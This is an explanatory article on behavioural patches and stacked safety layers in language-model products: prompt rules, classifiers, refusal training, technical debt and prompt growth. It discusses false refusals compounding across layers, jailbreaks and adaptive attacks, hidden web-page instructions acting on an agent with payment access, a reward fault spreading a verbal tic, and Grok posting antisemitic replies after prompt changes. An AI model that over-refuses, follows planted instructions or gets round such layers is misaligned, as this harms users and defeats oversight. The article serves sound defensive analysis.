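# Behavioural patches to language models and the fragility of stacked safety layers

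## Behavioural patches, safety layers and technical debt

A behavioural patch is a change to an AI system that suppresses an unwanted behaviour without removing its cause. For example, a developer can instruct a chatbot that flatters its users to be candid, or put a filter in front of one that gives dangerous help. A root-cause fix changes the source of the behaviour, which may be the training data, the reward used in training, or the design of the product around the model. Patches are usually much quicker, and some problems have no known root-cause fix.

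Behavioural patches are appealing partly because of how large language models work. A model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Programmers did not write these weights and cannot search them for a faulty line. A failure mode is a recurring kind of unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, dangerous help or drift in long conversations. When developers find one, they often work around the model by adding a safety layer, a component meant to stop unwanted behaviour, or by adjusting an existing layer. All the safety layers that act on the same request form a stack. It is an open question whether such a stack removes a failure or only delays it.

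### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products must never be mixed. The question is harmless, and a good answer may prevent an accident. But it shares most of its vocabulary with a request for help making a toxic gas, so it is a useful test case for every safety layer.

The product's software first joins the question to the system prompt, a text that the developer places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. This is the easiest place for a patch, because adding a sentence takes minutes and needs no training. Developers have used it for matters as small as a model's frequent use of certain creature words. A new sentence also reaches every conversation at once. Dingler (2026) recalls in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* that in May 2025 one unreviewed change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, pushed political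 content into thousands of unrelated conversations. In response, xAI published its prompts and required review of prompt changes.

The next layer is an input classifier, which is either a separate model or a probe, a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity. It scores the question, and the software blocks anything above a threshold. Developers can patch the classifier by lowering the threshold or adding training examples that resemble the latest failure. Some deliberately set the threshold low enough to flag some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. They can also use a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

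If the question gets through, the main model answers it. That model has already gone through several stages of training, typically including refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain requests. The patch for a new failure here is more refusal training, using examples of that failure. Unlike adding a line to a prompt, this changes the model's weights, but only testing can show whether it is a deeper fix.

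An output classifier then scores the answer, either while the model is writing it or afterwards. It can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question that the input classifier may miss. Developers usually patch it by adding a new category of forbidden content. Usage limits count messages or minutes, and a session cap stops a conversation that has gone on too long or a user who returns too often. A developer whose model drifts after many turns can shorten the cap without fixing the drift. Finally, people or programs monitor the logs for patterns of misuse. Monitoring cannot undo an answer, but it can lead to a suspended account or show the developer where the next patch should go.

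Products differ in the order of these steps, and many omit some, but a harmless question always has to pass every layer. If five layers each wrongly stop one harmless question in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, the stack stops nearly five in a hundred (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049), though the team responsible for any single layer sees only its own one per cent. Each wrongly stopped question is a false refusal, a term that also covers harmless requests that a fallback sends to a weaker model.

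### What "brittle" can mean

Critics of safety layers often call them brittle, and the word covers three complaints that call for different remedies.

Input brittleness means that a small change to the input defeats the layer. For example, a brittle filter might block a question but pass the same question with two words changed. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safety layers. Researchers measure a layer's resistance to jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. This rate depends heavily on who is attacking. A layer can have a rate close to zero on a fixed test set and still fail against an adaptive attack, one developed against that particular defence.

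Dingler explains well how prompts in particular become fragile. A developer writes a line, tries it on a handful of inputs and stops when the unwanted behaviour disappears. Dingler calls this manual overfitting, because the developer has fitted the wording to the visible examples and kept back no fresh ones to check it against. The argument covers prompts of every sort, including ones that summarise support tickets, but the problem is worse in safety work, where other people are actively looking for inputs the developer did not try.

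Coupling brittleness means that a change to one component breaks another. For example, a probe is trained to read the main model's internal activity as it is at the time of training. When the developer later updates the main model, the same question produces slightly different activity, but the probe and its threshold stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested frozen probes on models that had gone through further training, and measured changes in the operating point, which is the balance of catches and false alarms at a given threshold. For the same amount of further training, safety-oriented training moved the operating point more than general training did. Patching a model through safety training can therefore disturb another safety layer more than an ordinary update does.

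It is less clear how much change a classifier can tolerate. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that safety classifiers fail sharply when the internal representations they read drift by around 1 to 2 per cent. Their accuracy collapsed while their stated confidence stayed high, so monitoring confidence would not have revealed the failure. The paper recommends retraining such classifiers with every model update. However, it simulated drift with noise, and real updates can do less damage. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes* includes a real update from the base version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-following version. The frozen threshold's false-alarm rate stayed within the twofold change that the study used as its cut-off. Together, these results suggest that an update may silently break a probe, and that nobody can tell which updates will do so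 without checking.

The same thing happens to prompts. Dingler cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who gave the same task to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version got 84% right and the June version only 51%. An application with prompts tuned to the March version would have degraded even though nobody had changed it.

Maintenance brittleness means that each addition makes the next change harder. Someone who wants to shorten a system prompt of sixty rules must first find out what each rule was for, and the person who knew may have left. Dingler lists typical leftovers, including magic phrases whose purpose nobody remembers and a stray "IMPORTANT!!!" of unknown origin. Deleting one is risky, while adding another seems harmless. Developers' edits fit this pattern. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) examined 1,262 changed prompts in software repositories and sorted the edits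 into 1,463 distinct changes. Removals made up 8.8% of them and restructuring 2.0%. Prompts therefore mostly grow, but the study did not measure whether later edits took longer.

### From a loan to a tangle

Software engineers call this third kind of trouble technical debt. The metaphor comes from Cunningham (1992), *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, which describes building a program for managers of short-term securities and compares shipping first-draft code to going into debt. Cunningham wrote that a little debt speeds development, provided that the team pays it back promptly with a rewrite. Otherwise "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt", and the debt can bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill.

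Later retellings of that short passage tend to omit two details. The code worked and customers were happy with it, but it made work harder for the programmers who had to extend it. Cunningham also thought repaying the debt was manageable because the team had built the program from self-contained modules and could rewrite one part without disturbing the others.

Technical debt is now usually defined more broadly, as design or implementation choices that are expedient in the short term but can make a future change more costly or impossible. *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* (Bogner, Verdecchia and Gerostathopoulos, 2021) adopts this definition from a 2016 seminar. Its review of 21 studies found most of the established kinds of debt in AI systems, often in altered form, and four new kinds, concerning data, models, configuration and ethics.

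*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), the study that started this line of research, challenged the modularity on which Cunningham had relied. Sculley, Holt and colleagues wrote it as Google engineers who maintained large machine learning systems. Programmers keep ordinary modules separate by specifying what each one must do, but developers turn to machine learning when nobody can write that specification, so the boundaries between components are weak from the start. The result is entanglement. A model that draws on many signals balances them against each other, and if one signal changes, the right weight for all the others may change too. The paper summarises this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and extends the principle to training settings, data selection and thresholds.

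Entanglement causes more problems when engineers build one model on top of another. When a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, the quick way is to train a small second model that corrects the first one's output. Another team may then train a model to correct the corrected output. Sculley and colleagues call such a chain a correction cascade.

Suppose a model scores requests for danger on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software blocks anything that scores 0.5 or above. The model is known to score everything about chemistry 0.3 too high. The question about cleaning products should score 0.3 but scores 0.6, so the software blocks it. Retraining the model would take weeks, so a second team adds a correction that subtracts 0.3 from the score of any chemistry request, and the false refusals stop. Some months later, the first team releases a better model without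 the fault, but the correction stays in place, so chemistry requests now score 0.3 too low.

| Request | Score it deserves | Old model | Old model, corrected | New model | New model, same correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cleaning products must not be mixed? | 0.3 | 0.6 (blocked) | 0.3 (passes) | 0.3 (passes) | 0.0 (passes) |
| Help in making a toxic gas | 0.7 | 1.0 (blocked) | 0.7 (blocked) | 0.7 (blocked) | 0.4 (passes) |

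The first model is now right about both requests and the correction works as intended, but the system helps with the toxic gas. If the first team tests its new model inside the full system, it will find that the improvement makes the system worse and may well shelve it. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. They suggest either teaching the first model to make the distinction itself or building a separate model for the second problem, though both take more resources than the correction did.

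Retraining is not always enough, though it looks like an easy cure in this example, where a retrained correction would learn to subtract nothing. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as one that makes a model better but makes a downstream model worse, even after the downstream model is retrained. They found such cases in a system like one a self-driving car might use, in which one model estimated depth from a pair of cameras and others used its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. A change in how they trained the depth model cut its error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the retrained car detector's average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75 in one design and from 33.64 to 32.78 in another. The new depth model was more accurate on nearby objects but less accurate on distant ones, which include most cars.

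In one design, the pedestrian detector's precision fell from 34.42 to 27.64, although the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved. Wu and colleagues traced the loss to the detector's training data, which still included distant pedestrians whose outlines had become noisier. When they trained the detector on nearby pedestrians alone, the better depth model raised precision from 30.53 to 34.20. Finding the cause required investigating a component that nobody had meant to change. Wu and colleagues also construct cases in which two models' errors cancel out, so correcting one model makes the combined result worse. These results don't show how often improving one model harms the whole system, but they do show that retraining everything afterwards does not always prevent this.

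A chatbot's stack is only partly a correction cascade. Its layers depend on the particular model underneath because developers choose thresholds and write rules while looking at that model's behaviour, but an output classifier does not usually adjust the input classifier's score. For example, a system prompt might say to answer household safety questions fully because the current model refuses too many of them. That line works as a correction to the current model, and under a successor that refuses fewer, it pushes towards answers the developer never wanted. Sculley and colleagues describe the same general pattern in a model that had adapted to a miscalibrated input signal, so that silently fixing the signal disrupted the model. They also warn that thresholds, which engineers often set by hand, may no longer be valid once the model has learned from new data.

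### When the debt is a safety gap

The technical debt metaphor can be extended to safety, but it then needs a third quantity, exposure, alongside principal and interest. Exposure is how much harm a safety gap can do in the current product.

A hypothetical case shows why exposure has to be counted separately from principal and interest. A company's chatbot summarises web pages, some of which contain hidden instructions aimed at the model. The company's only protection is a line in the system prompt that tells the model to ignore them. The principal of this debt is the work the company skipped, such as designing the system so that text from a web page cannot trigger any action. The interest is the continuing work of re-testing the line with each new model and adding exceptions to it. While the chatbot only writes summaries, the exposure is modest, because a successful attack produces a bad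 summary. Then the company connects the chatbot to e-mail and payments, which makes it an agent, a system that can act through other software as well as write text. The exposure is now larger because the same attack can send money, even though the prompt line and the skipped work have not changed.

Behavioural patches differ from the technical debt Cunningham described, where the interest was slower programming for the developers who took on the debt. Much of the harm from patches falls on users and outsiders, who never agreed to the debt, and it can rise suddenly because of a decision in another department. Unlike untidy code, a weak safety layer also gets worse when an adversary finds out about it.

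### How much prompt debt there is

The published counts of prompt-related debt go back to one study. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) looked for self-admitted technical debt, meaning shortcuts that programmers admit to in code comments, typically ones beginning with "TODO" or "FIXME". They started from an existing collection of 93,142 Python files that use language models, drawn from 37,944 public repositories by January 2024. Removing files that did not match the search terms or had no single-line comments left 70,884. Cleaning reduced 1.3 million comments to 340,840. An automatic detector and a keyword search then found 6,042 admissions of debt, or 1.77% of the cleaned comments, in about one file in twenty.

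Aljohani and Do sampled 998 admissions, and two people labelled each one independently. Their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect). The results for the categories specific to language models follow.

| Subject of the admitted debt | Comments out of 998 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 66 | 6.61% |
| Model settings, such as how random the output is | 45 | 4.51% |
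| Frameworks that connect models to other software | 43 | 4.31% |
| Cost of use | 21 | 2.10% |
| Fine-tuning and examples for the model to learn from | 6 | 0.60% |

Prompts are the largest of these categories. This is the finding other writers repeat, but it is easy to overstate. The five categories together make up 181 of the 998 comments, so more than four-fifths of the admitted debt in these files was not specific to language models. The comments about prompts that Aljohani and Do quote concern missing templates, excessive length and output in the wrong format, not safety rules. The files also date from January 2024 or earlier, when far fewer products ran on agents with long system prompts.

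Dingler makes the opposite objection, that the count is far too low. Developers can admit only the debt they can see. If nobody has written down what a prompt should do, there is no definition of failure, and if nobody runs tests, nobody can tell when it gets worse. Dingler concludes that most prompt debt is silent and surfaces as incidents, such as the Grok change or the refund policy that an Air Canada chatbot invented and a tribunal held the airline to. The argument that silent debt exists is persuasive, but Dingler gives no figure, so "most" is a conjecture.

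Dingler's economic explanation for the silence applies directly to safety layers. Ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to repeat, but every test of a prompt costs money in proportion to the number of test inputs, samples per input (since the same input can produce different outputs) and model calls per answer. With 500 inputs, 5 samples and 4 calls, checking one edited sentence takes 10,000 calls, while trying it twice in a chat window takes seconds.

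### Where the metaphor holds

Some debt is sensible, and Cunningham said so from the start. Suppose a patch costs *c* now and *i* per month to keep, counting re-testing, false refusals and the expected harm from whatever it misses. A root-cause fix costs *R* today and *R′* if it waits *n* months. Patching first is the cheaper course when

*c* + *n·i* + *R′* < *R*.

The inequality can easily hold. If the developer will train a new model in three months anyway, *R′* may be a small fraction of *R*, and if it plans to retire the product, *R′* is zero. The inequality even understates the case for patches, because a root-cause fix takes time and users need protection in the meantime. But *n* tends to grow after complaints stop, and *i* rises as other components come to depend on the patch. Both weaken the case for patching.

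Few people can put numbers on technical debt. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that the metaphor provides no strict metric, and they add that a team's speed is not evidence of low debt, since moving quickly often creates it. Ten years later, *Measuring the Impact of Technical Debt on Development Effort in Software Projects* (2025) still found no standard way to measure the effect on development and costs, and it treated whether technical debt incurs interest at all as an open question. *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020) repeats an earlier finding that developers waste 23% of their time on technical debt, but that figure describes ordinary software, and applying it to safety patches would be guesswork.

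The debt metaphor fits best when a known root-cause fix exists and somebody has chosen to postpone it. Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems*, classify a shortcut that developers took knowingly as debt, and an inefficiency that comes to light only in testing as a flaw. By that standard, some of what Dingler calls silent debt is not debt. Safety adds a harder case, in which everyone knows about the gap and nobody knows how to close it. Dingler regards the hidden-instruction attack as structurally unsolved for as long as instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A company that patches against it has not skipped an available repair, although it did choose to deploy. Calling that gap "debt" suggests that the company knows how to fix it, when finding a fix is still a research problem.

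### Four tests for a patch

Since the amounts are hard to measure, it is more useful to ask what would make the failure come back. There are four tests for this, and each can be run on a real system.

The removal test is to take the patch out and see whether the unwanted behaviour returns. If it does, its cause is still there. The test is simple for a prompt line or a classifier, which a developer can switch off in a copy of the system. Refusal training cannot be switched off, so researchers have to compare the model with an earlier version or measure how much further training brings the behaviour back. A patch that fails this test can still be useful, but somebody has to keep it in place for as long as the product runs.

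The variation test checks for input brittleness by keeping the patch and changing the input. The tester rewords the request, translates it, or makes it only after a hundred turns of conversation. How much the test reveals depends on the person running it. Withstanding testers who knew the defence and had time to work on it is much stronger evidence than passing a published list of prompts, which shows little once developers have trained against that list.

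The succession test checks whether a patch still works when the next model arrives. A prompt line can be copied over unchanged, but it may affect the new model differently. Refusal training has to be redone at least in part, and the signals that a frozen probe reads may have shifted. Patches can also fail because of the new model's abilities, not just its new weights. Longer context windows, for example, reopened weaknesses that had seemed closed. A root-cause fix should hold up better if the developer keeps the corrected data or reward for the next training run.

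The neighbour test checks whether a layer still works after another layer changes. The correction in the toxic-gas example fails this test because it caused no problems until someone improved the model beneath it. Of the four tests, this is probably the one developers skip most often, because the number of checks grows with the number of layers. Six layers form fifteen pairs, and changing any one layer requires five new checks, each of which adds to the cost of model calls. Determining whether different layers miss the same attacks requires separate evidence, because they can do so even when they don't interfere with each other.

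## Rules added to the system prompt

A rule in the system prompt is ordinary text. The model generates each token of its answer from all the text in its context, including that rule, the other rules, the conversation and any documents. A new rule makes some continuations more likely and others less likely without changing the model's weights, and nothing in this process checks whether the answer complied. Developers do train models to prioritize the system prompt over what users and documents say, but models learn this as a tendency with exceptions, whereas an operating system enforces access rights.

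A system prompt might contain one rule to answer household safety questions fully, added after users complained about refusals, and another never to describe how to produce a toxic gas, added after a later incident. Both apply when a user asks which cleaning products must never be mixed. A full answer names the dangerous pairs, which on a strict reading describes how to produce the gas. If the prompt doesn't specify which rule takes priority, the answer depends on how the model happens to weigh them, and a small change in the user's wording can change it.

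The text of a rule can also affect answers in unintended ways. In September 2026 Anthropic added a ban on drawing protected characters to the system prompt of its chatbot, Claude. The ban includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog and the model offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, tried the parent's request, and Claude offered the same skateboarding axolotl in almost the same words as the example.

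### Why rules are cheap to add and hard to delete

One bad answer is enough reason to add a rule to a system prompt, but deleting the rule safely requires knowing what the model would do without it. A developer can remove the rule from a copy of the prompt and rerun the tests, but rules overlap. If two rules both discourage flattery, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both brings the flattery back. To be sure which of *n* rules are needed, the developer would have to test all 2ⁿ subsets, which is more than 10¹⁸ for a prompt of sixty rules. Someone who knows why a colleague wrote the rule can skip nearly all of these tests and check only for the failure it was meant to prevent.

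Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, makes this argument and tests it on the instruction files that programmers keep for coding agents. These files belong to individual software projects rather than AI companies' products, but they are prompts that people edit over time, and their full history is public. Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions across 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file rose by 226% over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39.

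Of the deleted instructions, 67.2% disappeared in edits that each removed at least three-quarters of a file. Starting over avoids having to justify each deletion. Rewriting doesn't help for long, though. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through their first rewrite, the median number of instructions fell by 73.1%, then grew by 4.8% per edit, faster than the 2.8% before the rewrite.

A short model explains why growth need not level off. Let *ρ(a)* be the chance that anyone can still recover the reason for a rule after *a* edits, and *s(a)* the chance that the rule is superfluous by then. A careful maintainer deletes it only if both hold, so the chance of deletion at age *a* is roughly *ρ(a)·s(a)*. If *ρ* shrinks by a fixed proportion with every edit, these chances add up to a finite total over the rule's whole life, even if the rule becomes useless early on. Some share *S* of all rules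 therefore survives indefinitely. With *A* new rules per edit, the prompt holds about

*A·S·t*

rules after *t* edits, and it keeps growing in a straight line although the task has not changed. Fitted to the repositories, the model gives reasons a half-life of 3.1 edits and puts *S* at 74.5%, leaving wholesale rewrites aside.

The deletion data fit forgetting better than two other explanations. Old rules were deleted less often than new ones, whereas they should have been deleted more often if rules mostly went out of date. Deletions also didn't closely follow the curve expected if weak rules were removed early and good ones stayed. Programmers deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which also suggests forgetting. This evidence is decent but correlational, so Chakrabarti also ran an experiment in which AI models maintained prompts over 51 rounds, seeing only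 noisy feedback about what the prompt had to achieve. Some could attach comments recording why they had added each rule, but the model carrying out the task never saw the comments. Prompts without comments ended up 211.3% larger than a reference prompt, compared with 1.4% larger for prompts with comments, and both met the same 44% of the hidden requirements.

Without comments giving the reasons for instructions, prompts grew more when a more capable model maintained them. Prompts maintained by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, ended at 1.68 times the reference size, while those maintained by the much stronger Opus 5 ended at 6.72 times. Using better AI to maintain prompts will probably not stop the growth unless the reasons are written down. In the public files, only 0.9% of instructions included a reason.

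### How many rules a model can follow

Models do not reliably follow every line of a long prompt. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested this with a benchmark called IFScale. The model writes a business report that must include every word on a list of 10 to 500 words, and a program counts how many appear. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when the list had 500. Some models had near-perfect scores on lists of up to 150 words or more before declining, others declined steadily, and the weakest dropped sharply almost at once. The errors were overwhelmingly omissions. With around 150 to 200 words, models missed later items on the list noticeably more often than earlier ones, which is a problem for developers who add each new patch at the end of the prompt.

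Those figures are now out of date. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reran the test on 2026 models, and they scored 100% at 500 words. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that finding the new limits took a vocabulary of 10,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000, while GPT-5.5 held 99% accuracy up to that point, apart from one dip. Arize concludes that length is now mainly a question of cost.

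That conclusion is premature for safety rules. Including a given word is about the easiest instruction to follow, and Arize itself describes the test as a proxy. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a somewhat more varied set of rules, which specified the length, opening, closing sentence and number of paragraphs of a short essay and listed required and forbidden words. Its measure was also stricter, because an answer counted only if it obeyed every rule.

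| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Much of the apparent contradiction between the results of Eliav and Arize comes from the scoring. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently, follows all eighty rules in only 1.7% of its answers (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017), while 99% accuracy on 5,000 words still leaves out about fifty. An average is the right measure when every rule matters a little. But a developer who has put one line about self-harm among eighty about tone and formatting needs to know how often that line fails, and neither score measures that.

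Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to find a single number for how many rules a model can follow. The model had to replace certain words with others in meaningless text, so that every rule was equally hard and none interfered with another. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could follow about 37 or 38 such rules with 95% of the replacements correct. When every word in the text needed replacing, the figure halved to 18 or 19. So the number of rules a model can follow depends on how often they apply. A rule that is relevant once a month probably takes up less of the model's capacity than one that affects every sentence.

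Kutomanov also reviews an earlier experiment in which Mittal gave models formatting rules together with a demanding second task. Compliance fell by 2 to 21% overall and by up to half for requirements on the end of the answer, but hardly fell for prohibitions. This is mildly reassuring because many safety rules are prohibitions, although they are much vaguer than a formatting ban and a user may be trying to get around them. In another result from the review, measured compliance depended heavily on how it was checked. When models were given ten instructions at once, a program found that 21.3% of answers satisfied all of them, while a language model acting as judge put the figure at 65.7%.

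### When rules conflict

Adding a rule can make an existing one impossible to follow. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested three models on up to 20 instructions drawn at random from a pool of 22, on matters such as format, length and required sections. With one instruction, the models complied about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

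The fall partly reflects the design of the test, because Anand and Chattaraj did not screen out impossible combinations. One instruction required output in JSON, a strict data format, and nine of the others can't be satisfied inside JSON. A draw of twenty from the 22 instructions includes the JSON one about nine times in ten, so a perfect score was usually impossible. The argument for testing this way is that real prompts aren't screened either. The 216 pairs of instructions that could be satisfied together are more interesting. In about 12% of them, models broke one or both instructions far more often than their record on each alone would predict. For example, models never produced exactly five bullet points together with a section on assumptions.

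The same study tested a remedy in which a language model rewrote the whole list once, merging overlapping rules and stating which rule takes precedence in a conflict. This raised compliance by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini, but made no reliable difference for Sonnet, the strongest of the three.

Commercial prompts contain contradictions of this kind. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, took apart the 1,490-line system prompt that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used in February 2026. Mason labelled 21 places where passages interfered with each other, four of them direct contradictions. One part of the prompt told the model always to use a particular tool for keeping task lists, and the instructions for saving and submitting code told it never to use that tool. Mason infers that separate teams wrote the two parts. Thirteen more cases were the same rule repeated in slightly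 different words, which is harmless until someone edits one copy. A simple automatic check could have caught 20 of the 21. (Language models that Mason asked to read three vendors' prompts produced 152 further observations, but an October 2026 correction concedes that nobody recorded human verdicts on them.)

*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested whether policies in the system prompt override competing text from elsewhere, using agents that use tools and write files. In all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the agents followed a policy less often when it came first in the system prompt than when the same words appeared in a user's message. Moving the policy after the competing text made the open models Qwen 3 and gpt-oss follow it 12 to 48% more often, but an attacker's text also benefits from coming last. Few replies mentioned the conflict.

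When there is no conflict, Eliav found that placement mattered about as much but in no consistent direction. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. A placement tuned on one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

Stronger wording helps to a degree. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) gave 32 models instructions from a user and conflicting instructions inside a tool's output, such as a web page. As the system prompt's warning about tool output became more forceful, average compliance with the user rose from 63.4% to 69.3% and then 76.2%. Even the strongest warning failed about a quarter of the time, and the average did not predict which models would benefit. The company whose chatbot summarises web pages and then gains access to payments should therefore benefit from a firmer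 warning, but would need far more protection than that.

### A prompt line for a fault in the reward

The creature words mentioned earlier are a rare case where a developer has published both the patch and the cause of the behaviour. In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, though nobody found this alarming at the time.

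Mentions of goblins jumped again with GPT-5.4, and most came from one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the effect. But the habit had been growing from release to release, which suggested that training was also a cause.

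In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, an effect nobody had intended.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Some rewarded answers contained the tic, so the model produced it more often, and developers then reused the model's answers as examples for further training. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were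 legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, so removing the Nerdy prompt had not been enough. OpenAI therefore added a line against mentioning creatures to the prompt in Codex, its coding agent. It also published a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who want the creatures back.

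This is close to the best case for a behavioural patch. The failure was trivial, the developer knew its cause, and the root-cause fix was ready for later models, so the line in the system prompt could be temporary. The reason for the line is also public, so a future maintainer can tell when to delete it. The spread of the habit is less reassuring, because a reward that slightly favoured overconfident answers could spread overconfidence by the same route. That would be harder to detect than mentions of goblins, since there would be no single word to search for.

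### A few lines with large effects

In April 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw a system prompt rule limiting the length of Claude Code's responses. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so the team added the rule while tuning Claude Code for the model before release. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing found no problems, and the rule went live with the model on 16 April.

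Users had already been complaining about Claude Code since early March, because Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning and a bug was discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The changes overlapped, so they looked like one vague decline. While investigating, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did (ablation) and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the rule on 20 April, four days after shipping it.

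In an ablation, the developer makes one copy of the prompt for each line, leaves that line out and runs the same tests on every copy. If the score goes up without a line, that line was doing harm. Effects of this size are easy to miss because, on a hypothetical test of 500 tasks with a 70% success rate, two independent runs of the same system typically differ by nearly three percentage points by chance. Overlapping rules also complicate the method. Anthropic attributes the damage to the length rule in combination with other prompt changes, and removing one line at a time can reveal such a combination without showing which other lines were involved.

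The rule addressed a quirk of Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which did not have that quirk. Anthropic has since told its engineers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to roll out risky changes gradually.

On 8 July 2025, the X account of xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Two days earlier, xAI had added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Many observers blamed that instruction, and xAI deleted it. On 12 July, however, xAI attributed the posts to different instructions, which an update had activated for about 16 hours. These instructions were to show no fear of offending the politically correct, to match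 the tone and context of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said it had identified them through ablations.

None of these lines mentions hatred. An instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless when the post is about football, but when the post was extremist, the instruction conflicted with the model's training to decline and, according to xAI, often overrode it. The company stressed that the underlying model had not changed, so the repair was quick, but tests of the model alone could not have caught the problem.

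### Growth and pruning

By mid-2026 Anthropic had concluded that it was giving its best coding models too many rules. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". In transcripts of its staff's work, Anthropic had found single requests that instructed the model both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted but had to reason about the contradiction. Anthropic replaced the old prompt's instruction to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line, with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

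In July 2026, the Claude Code team explained the change in more detail in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Cat Wu describes instructions that were right about 90% of the time, such as always testing a change to a web page. The model receives such a rule on every request, even when it is wrong, as when the user only wants one word replaced. Thariq Shihipar adds that Claude responds especially strongly to prohibitions, which cause confusion when a user later asks for the opposite. Anthropic now keeps a separate prompt for each model, and the older models still get the full version. So the deleted rules had been making up for weaker judgement, and better training removed the need for them.

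That is good evidence about coding but much weaker evidence about safety, which coding evaluations don't measure. Anthropic explains that some of the early guidance was strict because the team wanted to avoid worst cases such as deleted files. If removing a rule caused one such accident in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would show none about 90% of the time. Wu told Willison that the team is not completely confident in its tests of prompt changes and is still adding behaviour tests to its capability tests.

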